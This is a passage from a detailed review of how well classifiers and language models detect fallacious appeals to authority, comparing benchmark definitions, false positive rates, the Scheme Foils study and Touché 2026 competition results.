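The scores in the table may reflect differences in style as well as in definition. Alhindi and colleagues blame inconsistent definitions for the uneven results on this label, and Argotario, which defines it narrowly, scores highest. But players and teachers write examples that are meant to be recognisable, while journalists and people posting about Covid-19 are not trying to illustrate a fallacy. The smallest tests are also unreliable. On Covid-19, a smaller version of T5 scored 0.57, more than twice as much as the larger one, but eight items are too few to show which is better.

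These per-class results also give F1 without precision and recall. An F1 of 0.48 could come from a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.77, or the other way round. In the first case, about two in three of the detector's flags would be wrong, while in the second, most would be right but the detector would miss about two in three of the bad appeals. Someone who wants to avoid flagging legitimate appeals to climatologists would much prefer the second detector, even though both have the same F1.

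Pan and colleagues tested general language models without giving them any training examples. GPT-4's best macro-F1 was 0.80 on Argotario, 0.81 on Reddit, 0.51 on LOGIC, 0.42 on the debates and 0.35 on the propaganda corpus. On the last three, a T5 model trained on the dataset did better. The errors they report include labeling appeals to popularity as appeals to false authority. Llama 3, a small open model, overused the false-authority label, while GPT-4 was more likely to find no fallacy.

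The propaganda test had only one item in the popularity class. Macro-F1 averages the scores for 13 types, so that one item could move the result by up to 7.7 points out of 100. This is almost as large as the 8.0-point gap between GPT-4 and the best T5 model, which scored higher.

People also struggle to apply the labels. On 20 *MAFALDA* texts, four volunteers averaged an F1 of 0.75 at finding fallacious passages but only 0.19 at naming the exact type. GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 and 0.14 on the same tasks across the full set of 200 texts. The volunteers gave four different labels, including *ad populum*, to a sentence about reasonable gun regulations not leading to confiscation, which Helwe and colleagues consider sound. GPT-4 later scored 0.53 on *MAFALDA*, but that score is not comparable with the earlier ones because Pan and colleagues kept only the most frequent label for each text.

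### The "fake experts" class

Researchers on climate misinformation often use a narrower label. In the FLICC taxonomy, which the psychologist John Cook helped to develop, the F stands for "fake experts", which means presenting unqualified people or institutions as credible sources. This label would not cover Keller or a true report of what most climatologists think.

Francisco Zanartu, Cook and colleagues trained a classifier with this class in 2024 and found fake experts among the easiest fallacies to detect. Authority scored only 0.27 on the climate set of Alhindi and colleagues, but the tasks are different. Climate misinformation reuses a fairly small stock of false authorities, such as petitions signed by scientists from other fields, and a program can learn to recognise them by their wording. This helps it catch a known petition, but would not help it determine whether a new name belongs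 to a climatologist.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Papadopulos and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on LOGIC. Given only the list of fallacy names, GPT-4o reached 62.7 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.57, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 61.7 per cent and 0.55. Adding written definitions made little difference to either model's accuracy.

Adding patterns drawn from the training examples to the prompt worked better. Papadopulos and colleagues had one model explain why each training example was fallacious, and another condense the examples and explanations into a few patterns for each label. One pattern for red herrings, for example, describes a shift from the original question to a secondary topic. With these patterns, GPT-4o's scores rose to 73.2 per cent and 0.65, and o4-mini's to 72.2 per cent and 0.66.

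Some of the improvement may have come from better reasoning, but some must have come from learning how LOGIC uses its labels. Its "intentional fallacy" class includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and "no true Scotsman", whereas in textbooks the term usually refers to interpreting a work by what its author intended. A model that applied the textbook meaning correctly would still mislabel many of these items until it was given examples of LOGIC's usage.

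The T5 model that Alhindi and colleagues trained several years earlier had already reached 70 per cent and 0.66 on LOGIC, though with a different split between training and test items. Language models improved enormously in between and probably got better at recognising fallacies, so it is more likely that arbitrary labels are holding the scores down.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 argumentation tasks, including fallacy detection on LOGIC and the US debates. It averages the fallacy detection results with those from three other tasks into one score for reasoning about arguments. DeepSeek-R1-32b, an open model, scored 0.29 without examples. This average is meant for comparing models and is too broad to show how a model treats expert testimony.

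### What happens when researchers combine the datasets

To train one model on five datasets, Alhindi and colleagues had to give similar fallacies the same name. They renamed every authority class "irrelevant authority", including the one from the propaganda corpus. A sentence like the one about Dawkins therefore becomes a training example of irrelevant authority, although the annotators' instructions call Dawkins an expert on the subject.

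Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with their prompts. For the propaganda corpus, they defined the fallacy as citing a questionable authority who lacks credibility on the matter. A model that applied this definition correctly would be marked wrong on every passage that cites a qualified expert. Over all fallacy types in that corpus, GPT-4 scored slightly lower with definitions than without them, 0.33 against 0.35. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it does not suggest that the definitions matched the labels.

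In the same experiments, the 17 test items from LOGIC's credibility class appear under "doubt credibility", which the prompt describes as attacking or questioning someone's credibility. The original class covered arguments that rely on credibility. If the items kept their original content, the models were prompted to look for roughly the opposite of what the original label meant.

Models also do badly on datasets they weren't trained on. A T5 model trained on Argotario, LOGIC and Reddit had a macro-F1 of 0.13 on the propaganda corpus, compared with 0.38 for one trained on that corpus alone. Differences in topic and style contribute to this gap, as do labels missing from the first model's training data, so the conflicting definitions of authority can explain only part of it.

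### What a reported error rate can mean

Suppose 100 comments each cite one person and give no other evidence, and in 60 of them that person is an expert on the subject. An annotator following Argotario would label the other 40 fallacious, while one following the propaganda corpus would label all 100.

Suppose one detector has information on everyone's qualifications and flags only the 40 irrelevant authorities, while a second has no information about anyone and flags every comment that cites a person.

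| | F1 with Argotario's definition | F1 with the propaganda corpus's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only irrelevant authorities | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Flags every citation | 0.57 | 1.00 |

A detector could therefore score 0.57 with perfect judgement about experts or with none, and readers cannot tell which from the score and the label "appeal to authority" alone.

The false positive rate changes even more. Under Argotario's definition, the second detector wrongly flags all 60 sound citations. Under the other definition, it makes no mistakes, because no citation of this kind counts as sound.

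Annotators' mistakes also account for some recorded errors. Alhindi and colleagues had an expert review 70 passages from the propaganda corpus on which their model disagreed with the official label. The expert agreed with the official label in 75 per cent of cases, the model in 15 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. The passages were divided equally among 14 techniques, so only five concerned authority. That is too few to estimate how often the official authority labels are wrong, but the overall result suggests that readers shouldn't treat a difference of a few points between detectors as meaningful.

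A dataset with a clear definition and careful annotators can still provide little evidence about sound appeals if it contains hardly any. In CoCoLoFa, Yeh and colleagues counted 12 of 237 comments as "fallacy-like but valid". Comments like the one about Keller belong in that group. A detector that got all 12 wrong and the other 225 right would be 95 per cent accurate.

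## Recognising a scheme versus judging its use

A program that flags every citation of an expert as fallacious will do well on any test in which nearly all such citations are fallacious. Researchers need to test it on both sound and fallacious arguments that share a scheme to find out whether it can tell good citations from bad ones. Earlier work on recognising schemes shows how well a program can identify them from wording alone.

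### Words that give a scheme away

In *Classifying Arguments by Scheme*, Feng and Hirst (2011) made what they believed was the first attempt to identify schemes automatically. They wanted to recover the unstated premises of arguments, and reasoned that a program could use an argument's scheme to infer which premise was missing. Their 393 arguments came from Araucaria, a database of annotated arguments from newspapers, court cases and other sources. The arguments covered the database's five most common schemes, which did not include expert opinion.

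Feng and Hirst gave the program lists of typical words and phrases for three of the schemes. "For example" and "such as" suggested an argument from example, "lead to" suggested an argument from cause to effect, and "want", "aim" and "should" suggested practical reasoning, which goes from a goal to an action. The program then classified arguments as using either a particular scheme or some other one, a test on which guessing scores 50 per cent. It scored 91 per cent for argument from example and for practical reasoning, and 70 per cent for cause to effect. It scored only 63 per cent on the remaining two schemes, which have fewer obvious cue words.

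Besides the wording, the program used human annotations of whether each argument's premises supported the conclusion jointly or separately. Without these annotations, its accuracy on argument from example fell from 91 to 72 per cent.

A later experiment, in Lawrence and Reed's *Combining Argument Mining Techniques* (2015), did include expert opinion. It had 47 examples of the scheme and trained a separate classifier for each of the scheme's parts. The classifiers used individual words, pairs of words, parts of speech and similarity to a few keywords, which were "expert", "experienced" and "skilled" for the statement of expertise and "said" for the report of what the expert asserted. F1 was 0.93 for the statement of expertise, 0.83 for the report and 0.62 for the conclusion. The conclusion is harder to find because it can be about anything and, as in "The heatwaves will get worse", may contain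 no word that marks it as an expert's opinion.

*Argument Mining Using Argumentation Scheme Structures* (Lawrence and Reed, 2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, covered four schemes but not expert opinion. For each scheme, at least one part could be recognised with an F1 between 0.78 and 0.91.

Schemes are much harder to recognise in live debate, where people leave out most of their premises. *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence, 2025) labelled 441 arguments from the BBC programme *Question Time* with 24 schemes. The two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.39 on the arguments they both labelled. The best model had an F1 of 0.29 on the individual schemes, and another reached 0.62 with the schemes grouped into eight families. *Multi-Class versus Means-End* (Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein, 2025) reported a best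 macro-F1 of 0.72 even with only four schemes, none of them expert opinion.

On the *Question Time* arguments, a model trained only on textbook-style arguments overused the "position to know" label. This is relevant to appeals to authority because the label is for arguments that rely on a speaker's background. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues attribute the error partly to the names of people and organisations in the text. Such a model might treat "Anna Keller lives near the station" as a claim to special knowledge.

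### Fourteen arguments in pairs

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, tested judgement more directly. They wrote fourteen short arguments, a sound one and a fallacious one for each of seven schemes. The sound argument in each pair has good answers to all its critical questions, and the fallacious one fails at least one.

In the sound argument from expert opinion, a professor of virology says that viruses can spread by sneezing. In the fallacious one, Stephen Hawking, whom the text calls an expert on AI, says that AI could end the human race. In the sound argument from popular opinion, most climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In the fallacious one, most of "the people we asked" agree that the Earth may be flat.

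Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence gave the arguments to GPT-4, without training examples, and to RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They had fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,038 fallacies from the Reddit and US debate datasets and 1,650 non-fallacious Reddit comments. Each model did two tasks: choosing among four fallacy names and "none", and deciding only whether the argument was a fallacy. The table shows the results for the two pairs.

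| Argument | RoBERTa, naming the type | GPT-4, naming the type | RoBERTa, fallacy or not | GPT-4, fallacy or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist on sneezing (sound) | Authority | None | Fallacy | None |
| Hawking on AI (fallacious) | Authority | Authority | Fallacy | Fallacy |
| Climate scientists on warming (sound) | Majority | Authority | Fallacy | None |
| People who were asked about a flat Earth (fallacious) | Majority | Majority | Fallacy | Fallacy |

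RoBERTa recognised the scheme every time but never distinguished its sound use from its fallacious use. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence think the sound arguments looked too much like the fallacies in its training data. GPT-4 separated both pairs when it only had to detect whether there was a fallacy. When it had to choose a type, it labelled the sound climate argument an appeal to authority, probably because of the word "scientists". That is a reasonable description of the scheme, since an appeal to expert consensus fits both the expert opinion and popular opinion schemes, but it is the wrong classification because the label means a fallacy on this list.

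GPT-4 correctly judged whether there was a fallacy in twelve of the fourteen arguments, and RoBERTa did so in eight. On ordinary test items from the two datasets, RoBERTa did much better, with a macro-F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for random guessing. Fourteen arguments are too few to rank two models, but one would expect this reversal if RoBERTa had mostly learned how these datasets use their labels.

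GPT-4 could also have sorted the two pairs correctly by judging whether each conclusion was true, without considering the source. The conclusions of both sound arguments are well-known truths, while those of the fallacious ones are a disputed prediction and a plain falsehood. The Hawking argument also includes the premise that he was an expert on AI, so a reader would have to know that he was a physicist to have a reason to reject it.

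### What the non-fallacious class contains

A benchmark would expose these mistakes if its non-fallacious class had enough sound arguments that use the same schemes as the fallacies. Singh and colleagues call such arguments scheme-matched. Two annotators looked for them in 183 items labelled non-fallacious in four datasets.

| Dataset | Items examined | Scheme-matched sound arguments | Other arguments | Not arguments |
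|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit corpus | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| *MAFALDA* | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 183 | 3 | 95 | 85 |

The items that were not arguments included fragments, questions and off-topic remarks. Most of the others were real arguments that used schemes with no corresponding fallacy in the label list. A program can correctly pass both kinds of item just by noticing that they use none of the listed schemes, such as citing an expert or appealing to a majority.

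These samples are small, so one item in 30 in CoCoLoFa is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about one in six. The annotators also agreed less on the scheme-matched items than on the rest, scoring 0.50 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. But the number is low in all four datasets, and a deliberate search did not turn up many more. The annotators confirmed ten of the 25 candidates that the researchers picked by hand.

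Sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy are rare, so they hardly affect a reported false positive rate. ModernBERT, fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa, flags 16.6 per cent of that dataset's non-fallacious comments. If one in 30 of those comments were a sound argument of this kind, flagging all of them rather than none would raise the rate by only 3.3 percentage points. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 16.6 per cent figure whether ModernBERT flags most of these arguments or few of them.

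Singh and colleagues also cite the errors ModernBERT makes on CoCoLoFa's fallacies. When the model mislabels a fallacy, the wrong label is "none" 76.9 per cent of the time and another fallacy the rest of the time. They take this to show that it can name fallacies but has trouble detecting them. A statistical test suggests that the pattern doesn't arise just because "none" is its most common answer. But these errors are missed fallacies, so they aren't direct evidence about the sound arguments it flags. ModernBERT may also have missed some of the fallacies because it failed to recognise the scheme.

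### Building the missing arguments

Since the datasets contain so few scheme-matched sound arguments, Singh and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write them. They started from comments that the datasets label as fallacies and asked for two new arguments on the topic of each one:

- The matched argument uses the same scheme as the fallacy, supports the same conclusion and answers the critical question that the fallacy fails.
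- The wrong-scheme argument is meant to be sound too, but uses the scheme of one of the other seven fallacies on CoCoLoFa's list.

Suppose the original comment is "The heatwaves here are going to get worse. A talk-show host said so this morning." A matched argument might be "It's only going to get hotter here, there was a climatologist on the radio explaining it." A wrong-scheme argument might be "The weather station has logged more hot days in every decade since 1960, so this isn't just one bad summer." This argument generalises from a sample, the scheme behind hasty generalisation.

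Gemini wrote each argument from scratch, at about the same length and in the same casual style as the original. An edited version of the fallacy would have kept most of the old wording, and a program might flag it for that reason alone. DeepSeek, a model from another company, then checked the results and rejected 128 of the 783 matched arguments for CoCoLoFa, nearly all because they departed from the required scheme. Singh and colleagues released the arguments that passed under the name Scheme Foils.

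Singh and colleagues include the wrong-scheme arguments because a high flag rate on machine-written comments could have several causes. A program might flag a comment because it is machine-written, or because its topic resembles that of fallacies in the training data. Either cause should affect both new arguments about equally. Singh and colleagues therefore compare how often a program gives each of them the original fallacy's label, in this example "appeal to authority". If it gives that label to the climatologist comment far more often than to the weather station comment, the cause must be a difference between the two, most likely the scheme.

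Singh and colleagues write that the two conditions differ in scheme "and nothing else", which is a little too strong. The matched argument has to keep the original conclusion, while the wrong-scheme argument only has to stay on topic. The instructions for wrong-scheme arguments also required Gemini to avoid the original fallacy's characteristic language completely. A program that reacts to words like "expert" and "said" would therefore seldom call these arguments appeals to authority, so the comparison can't show whether a program responds to the pattern of reasoning or only to its usual vocabulary. Neither response would involve judging whether the source deserves trust.

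### How often the programs flagged sound arguments

The table shows the false positive rates for ModernBERT on each benchmark's own non-fallacious class and on the matched arguments.

| Training data | Test data | Benchmark's own class | Matched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Reddit corpus | Reddit corpus | 5.7% | 62.0% |
| CoCoLoFa | Reddit corpus | 16.3% | 42.9% |
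| CoCoLoFa | Argotario, matched authority arguments only | 11.7% | 78.8% |

Training on Reddit increased the gap from 26.6 percentage points, shown in the third row, to 56.3 points. Programs often do badly on text from a source they weren't trained on, but if this had inflated the original gap, training on Reddit should have narrowed it. RoBERTa, trained on CoCoLoFa in the same way, had a gap of 50.7 points on that dataset, so the problem isn't limited to ModernBERT.

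Nearly four in five sound appeals to authority were flagged on Argotario, the clearest result for this type of argument. The effect did not extend to every fallacy type in that dataset. ModernBERT flagged only three of the 44 matched arguments for hasty generalization.

ModernBERT labelled 85.9 per cent of the wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they actually used, and 0.4 per cent, or three of 738, with the original fallacy. In the heatwave example, it would usually call the weather station comment a hasty generalization and almost never an appeal to authority. The instruction to avoid the original fallacy's language partly explains the 0.4 per cent, but not the 85.9 per cent. However, Gemini's prompt also required it to check that a reader could identify the new scheme, so these arguments may be unusually typical of their schemes.

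In all, ModernBERT flagged 93.5 per cent of the wrong-scheme arguments. This is not a false positive rate, because DeepSeek had not checked whether the arguments were sound. People accepted 77.5 per cent of the 40 they judged. If that share holds for the whole set, ModernBERT flagged about 92 per cent of the sound arguments even if it flagged every unsound one.

Singh and colleagues conclude that ModernBERT can identify an argument's scheme but has not learned to judge whether the argument applies it properly. The results strongly support the first claim. The second is less certain, because ModernBERT passed 41 per cent of the matched arguments. If it flagged every scheme it recognised, it must have failed to recognise the scheme in those it passed. That may be what happened, since the matched arguments were casual comments whose writer had instructions not to spell everything out. But ModernBERT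 may also have learned that some words, such as "climatologist", make an appeal to authority less likely to be a fallacy.

When it did flag a matched argument, it usually gave the original fallacy's label. Averaged over the eight fallacy types, matched arguments received that label 40.9 percentage points more often than wrong-scheme ones. The difference ranged from about 10 points, for appeal to nature, to 73 points. The difference for appeal to nature may be small because the word "natural" triggers that label regardless of the argument.

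### Language models that had not seen the benchmark

A classifier fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa might flag sound arguments only because its training data had so few of them. To check this, Singh and colleagues gave the same arguments, without any training examples, to three general language models: Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic, and the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They listed the eight fallacy names and "none" in the prompt and asked for only a label.

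| Model | CoCoLoFa's own class | Matched arguments | Extra use of the original label on matched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

The last column again compares matched with wrong-scheme arguments, and shows that all three models followed the scheme to a considerable extent. The false positive rates are less consistent. Qwen flagged matched arguments no more often than ordinary comments, and Sonnet 5 had a much smaller gap than ModernBERT. Haiku flagged more than half of the ordinary comments, which is too many for it to be useful with this prompt.

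Singh and colleagues then asked the models only whether each argument contained a fallacy, yes or no. The gap reversed for all three models. Sonnet 5 flagged matched arguments less often than ordinary comments by 7.7 percentage points, Qwen by 25.6 and Haiku by 33.2.

The likely explanation is that a list of fallacy names changes the task. A model given the first prompt has to find a name that fits before it can flag a comment. Most ordinary comments use none of the listed schemes, so "none" is the natural answer, while a comment that cites a climatologist closely resembles "appeal to authority". When the question is yes or no, the model can flag any bad reasoning, whether or not its name is on the list. GPT-4's answers about the climate scientists fit this explanation, since it flagged that argument when "appeal to authority" was one of the choices but not when the question was yes or no.

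Singh and colleagues take the reversal as a reason to distrust raw flag rates and rely on the comparison between matched and wrong-scheme arguments, which hardly depends on how readily a model flags arguments in general. That makes sense for studying what a model has learned, but someone who wants a detector for a news site also needs the raw rates, because they determine how many sound comments it will flag. The reversal is fairly encouraging for that use, since it suggests that changing the question can remove much of the bias against sound appeals. But the gaps alone don't show that the yes-or-no question gives a low false positive rate.

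Singh and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning for all three models, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could do if it worked through the critical questions first. Of the two Claude models, the more capable one followed the scheme less, so stronger models may well do better even without reasoning.

### Thirteen arguments that people wrote

Machine-written arguments may differ from real ones in ways that the wrong-scheme comparison does not reveal. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran ModernBERT on the 13 scheme-matched sound arguments that their annotators had confirmed in the existing datasets, three from the random samples and ten from the hand-picked candidates. It flagged seven of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the listed schemes and five of 85 items that were not arguments.

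If the scheme made no difference, seven or more of the 13 arguments would be flagged only about one time in a hundred, so the effect is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, because with so few arguments the true flag rate could be anywhere from 29 to 77 per cent, and hand-picked arguments may not be typical.

Six of the seven flagged arguments had a clearly identified scheme, and ModernBERT gave five of them the label for that scheme. It labelled the sixth, which cited the scientific consensus on climate change, an appeal to the majority. The model had learned to recognise arguments that cite how many people agree, but apparently did not take into account that these people were scientists.

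### Whether the constructed arguments are sound

The high flag rates are errors only if the matched arguments are sound. Three volunteers who had not written the study judged 72 of these arguments. They knew the scheme and the critical question but not the programs' labels, and they accepted 67 arguments (93.1 per cent) by majority vote. ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments they accepted (56.6 per cent), so unsound arguments in the set explain very little of the overall rate.

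The volunteers accepted only 77.8 per cent of appeals to authority, a lower share than for most other types. Given the sample size, that must be seven out of nine. If 22.2 per cent of Argotario's matched authority arguments were also unsound, and ModernBERT flagged all of those, it would still have flagged 73 per cent of the sound ones. Even if only half of the set were sound, the figure would be at least 58 per cent. These calculations use an error rate from other datasets, because the volunteers didn't judge any Argotario arguments, but the gap with the 11.7 per cent for ordinary comments is large enough to remain even if that rate is well off.

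A more basic problem is how anyone could tell whether an invented appeal to authority is sound. Gemini's instructions were to replace the unqualified source with a relevant expert and add "ONLY the minimum credential needed", with no years of experience or institution. In a typical case, a talk-show host becomes a climatologist. The volunteers could see that a climatologist is the right kind of expert for heatwaves, but they could not check that the climatologist exists or made the forecast, and quite possibly neither is true. The new wording covers Walton's critical questions about expertise and field, but not the other four. Readers must take the expert's assertion on trust, and they get no information about the expert's honesty, the evidence or what other experts think.

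Under the rules of Carneades, this is enough for a reader who accepts that the climatologist exists and made the forecast. A reader who thinks the commenter might have posted the forecast whatever the expert had said should give it less weight. Flagging the comment because credentials are easy to invent would be defensible but harsh, since the same policy would flag nearly every honest comment that cites an expert. ModernBERT's flags probably don't reflect such a policy, because it also flagged sound arguments on schemes that don't involve credentials, such as generalising from a sample.

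In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, Boudry objects to sorting arguments of the same form into good ones and fallacies, because he thinks good and bad arguments often share a form and almost always lie on a continuum. The study makes some allowance for this, since volunteers could choose "borderline", which counted against an argument. But an appeal to an unnamed climatologist, with no stated evidence or link to the interview, is near the middle of any such scale. A better test of judgement would also include stronger cases, such as a named climatologist whose forecast the program could look up, and check whether the program flags them less often.

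Whether the matched authority arguments count as sound depends on the dataset's definition of the fallacy. They are sound by Argotario's definition, so ModernBERT's flags on that dataset are mistakes. The propaganda corpus uses a broader definition, under which the arguments that offer only the expert's word would be fallacies. The three language models were given no definition, only the words "appeal to authority" in a list of fallacies. A model that took those words in the broad sense would have had to flag the appeal to the climatologist as well as the one to the talk-show host.

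## Training and testing on sound arguments that resemble fallacies

ModernBERT may flag sound appeals to climatologists as fallacies partly because its training data contained almost none of them. If such examples were added to the training data, training would adjust the network's weights each time it wrongly flagged one, and if they were added to the test data, those errors would lower its score. A study published in 2026 added sound arguments that resemble fallacies to the training data, and a competition the same year set out to include them in both the training and test data.

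### Pairs that differ in one step

Navyansh Singh, who later built Scheme Foils with two colleagues, had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments to add to CoCoLoFa's training comments (*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, 2026). Each pair has a sound argument and a fallacious one on the same topic, with much the same wording, length and tone. In one pair, the premise is that somebody hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The sound argument's conclusion is that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one's is that he must be a terrible guitar player.

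Researchers call such pairs counterfactual, because the second text shows roughly what the first would look like if its label were different. Because the words "12 hours" and "so" appear once under each label, they can't help the network tell the two texts apart, and training has to shift the weights towards whatever differs. In a less closely matched pair, a plant dies for lack of sunlight in one text and shortly after somebody plays rock music in the other, so a program could separate the two by the word "music".

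For an appeal to authority, the natural pair is the climatologist comment and the talk-show comment. Training on many such pairs would teach a network which job titles go with which topics, but that wouldn't help it classify a comment that names an authority without giving a job title.

Singh fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, to decide only whether an argument is fallacious. The main test used 300 arguments, half of them sound and most of them from Reddit. About 60 per cent of the sound arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which Singh expected a detector to mistake for signs of a fallacy.

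| Training data | Sound arguments flagged (of 150) | Fallacies missed (of 150) | F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 96 (64.0%) | 24 (16.0%) | 0.862 |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 54 (36.0%) | 0 | not given |
| CoCoLoFa and three copies of the pairs | 40 (26.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 0.866 |

A detector can reduce its false positives by flagging fewer arguments, but it then usually misses more fallacies. Here both kinds of error fell, so the pairs must have made the detector better at separating sound arguments from bad ones, at least on this test. The gain on CoCoLoFa was only 0.4 points out of 100, which is unsurprising for a benchmark with so few sound look-alikes, and the pairs would have seemed nearly useless if judged by that score alone.

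Singh trained each version only once, so the difference of 14 arguments between using one copy of the pairs and using three may be due to chance. The drop from 96 to 40 is probably too large to be chance. A bigger concern is that the test may have favored the method, because Singh collected and lightly paraphrased the Reddit arguments and also checked the training pairs. Singh found the arguments partly by searching for phrases like "is this a fallacy?"

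The study gives no separate figures for appeals to authority or to the majority. Its closest example is a commenter who cites "multiple studies" on exercise and resolves to go to the gym more often. The detector flagged this comment before it was trained on the pairs, but not afterwards. It isn't clear that the pairs include appeals to authority. Singh describes them as covering CoCoLoFa's eight fallacy types, but the types named as examples are *ad hominem*, straw man, false cause and appeal to emotion, and none of these is on CoCoLoFa's list. The pairs are public, so someone could count the appeals to authority. Until then, the fall from 64 to 26.7 per cent is good evidence for the method but rather weak evidence that it works on legitimate appeals to authority, such as citing climatologists.

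Some of the remaining 40 mistakes arose because the detector still tended to treat criticism of a source's credibility or funding as a personal attack. Someone who writes "An air-conditioning firm pays for Keller's research" is raising Walton's trustworthiness question, so the detector would be mislabelling a legitimate check on an appeal to authority as a fallacy.

### When the pairs backfire, and when a prompt does better

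Counterfactual training has also made detectors of sexism and hate speech flag more harmless text, according to *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022). The paper attributes this to the detectors relying more on the core features of hate speech and neglecting the context around them. A fallacy detector trained on pairs about talk-show hosts might likewise flag "A talk-show host interviewed Anna Keller this morning, and she expects worse heatwaves."

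More varied pairs might help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic, unrealistic sentences and that freer rewrites worked better as training data for classifying text as positive or negative. But freer rewrites also give the network more incidental differences to learn from, as in the plant example.

Singh also gave the 300 arguments to two general language models from 2024. When asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", Llama-3.1-8B flagged 54 per cent of the sound arguments and Llama-3.3-70B flagged 74 per cent. When the prompt briefly defined "VALID" and "FALLACY" and asked for one of them, the rates were 9.3 and 18.7 per cent. In the experiments with Claude and Qwen, a yes-or-no question removed the extra flagging of scheme-matched arguments, but evidently it doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate.

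Singh treats this sensitivity to wording as a reason to prefer the fine-tuned detector, because nobody can control how users phrase a request. That makes sense for a chatbot, but on a news site the operator writes the prompt once and the commenters never see it. With the better prompt, the smaller Llama model made fewer errors of both kinds than the fine-tuned detector, and newer models would probably do even better.

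### The Touché data

Touché based its 2026 competition on part of the Reddit corpus and chose the sound comments for their resemblance to fallacies. Each sound comment has a "resembles fallacy" tag that names the type of fallacy it might be mistaken for. One tagged "authority" is supposed to contain a legitimate appeal to authority. Singh and colleagues count 473 sound comments, 55 to 64 for each of the eight types.

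Besides detecting fallacies and naming their types, participants could classify sound arguments in a third sub-task. It uses two distinctions from Fabrizio Macagno's work. An argument is practical if it is about what to do and epistemic if it is about what is true. Its basis is internal if the argument relies on the subject matter, such as causes and consequences, and external if it relies on the source of a statement. "The heatwaves will get worse because emissions are rising" is epistemic and internal, while the climatologist comment is epistemic and external. Arguments from popular opinion also count as external.

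Every comment comes in several versions. The base version adds any context a reader needs from the thread, so "Both of them, garbage" becomes "Both of those Hondas were garbage." According to Touché's guidelines for participants, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the enhanced version with access to the labels. It reworked the base text to make the kind of argument clear and, in fallacious comments, to make the bad reasoning more explicit and central.

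The base version of the Honda complaint calls the brand overrated. In the enhanced version, two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and every Honda ever made is equally bad. This is a much worse argument than the one the Reddit user made. Sound comments were not enhanced, so the enhancement itself is a clue to the correct label.

### Detection scores

The table shows some of the detection results that Touché (2026) published. The counts follow from the precision and recall figures.

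| Team | Text | Macro-F1 | Sound comments flagged (of 118) | Fallacies missed (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grtsh (best on base text) | Base | 0.807 | 20 | 25 |
| UZHCL | Base | 0.751 | 15 | 42 |
| veritas, using RoBERTa | Base | 0.737 | 23 | 38 |
| Organisers' language model | Base | 0.460 | 91 | 26 |
| Seals-NLP (best on enhanced text) | Enhanced | 0.957 | 6 | 4 |
| veritas, using RoBERTa | Enhanced | 0.927 | 8 | 9 |
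| sevitha, using word counts | Enhanced | 0.884 | 14 | 13 |

The best base run wrongly flagged 20 of the 118 non-fallacious comments, a false positive rate of 16.9 per cent (recall of 0.831 on those comments). With so few comments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 25 per cent. UZHCL's system ranked lower but flagged fewer sound comments. A news site that mainly wanted to avoid flagging legitimate arguments might prefer it, even though it missed more than a third of the fallacies.

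The last row shows why the enhanced scores mean little. The sevitha team's method, TF-IDF, gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in a comment and falls with the number of other comments that contain it. It ignores nearly all word order and has no information about anyone's expertise. Even so, it scored 0.884 on enhanced text, well above the best system on base text. Another team's word-count method scored 0.875 on enhanced text. If counting words is enough to find most fallacies, the wording of the enhanced text must reveal the labels.

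Singh and colleagues ran ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa and never on Touché's data, on the sound comments. It flagged 26.2 per cent of the base versions as fallacious and 36.6 per cent of the enhanced ones. The rewriting therefore made a detector that had not been trained on such text more likely to flag sound arguments, while systems trained on enhanced text flagged very few of them. Those systems had probably learned how Claude rewrites a fallacy, which would not help them classify comments that Claude had not rewritten.

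Touché ranks the two kinds of run separately, but quoting 0.957 as the state of the art in fallacy detection would still be very misleading. The programme of the Touché (2026) workshop, held in September, includes Diana Markova's paper *The Case for Naturalistic Evaluation of Fallacy Detection*. Markova's team, helium, entered detection runs only on base text and scored 0.736.

### Authority, popularity and arguments from a source

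The sub-task on naming fallacies had 15 false appeals to authority and 12 appeals to popularity in its test set.

| Team | Text | Authority found (of 15) | Popularity found (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UZHCL (best on base text) | Base | 15 | 9 |
| grtsh | Base | 11 | 3 |
| veritas, using RoBERTa | Base | 10 | 7 |
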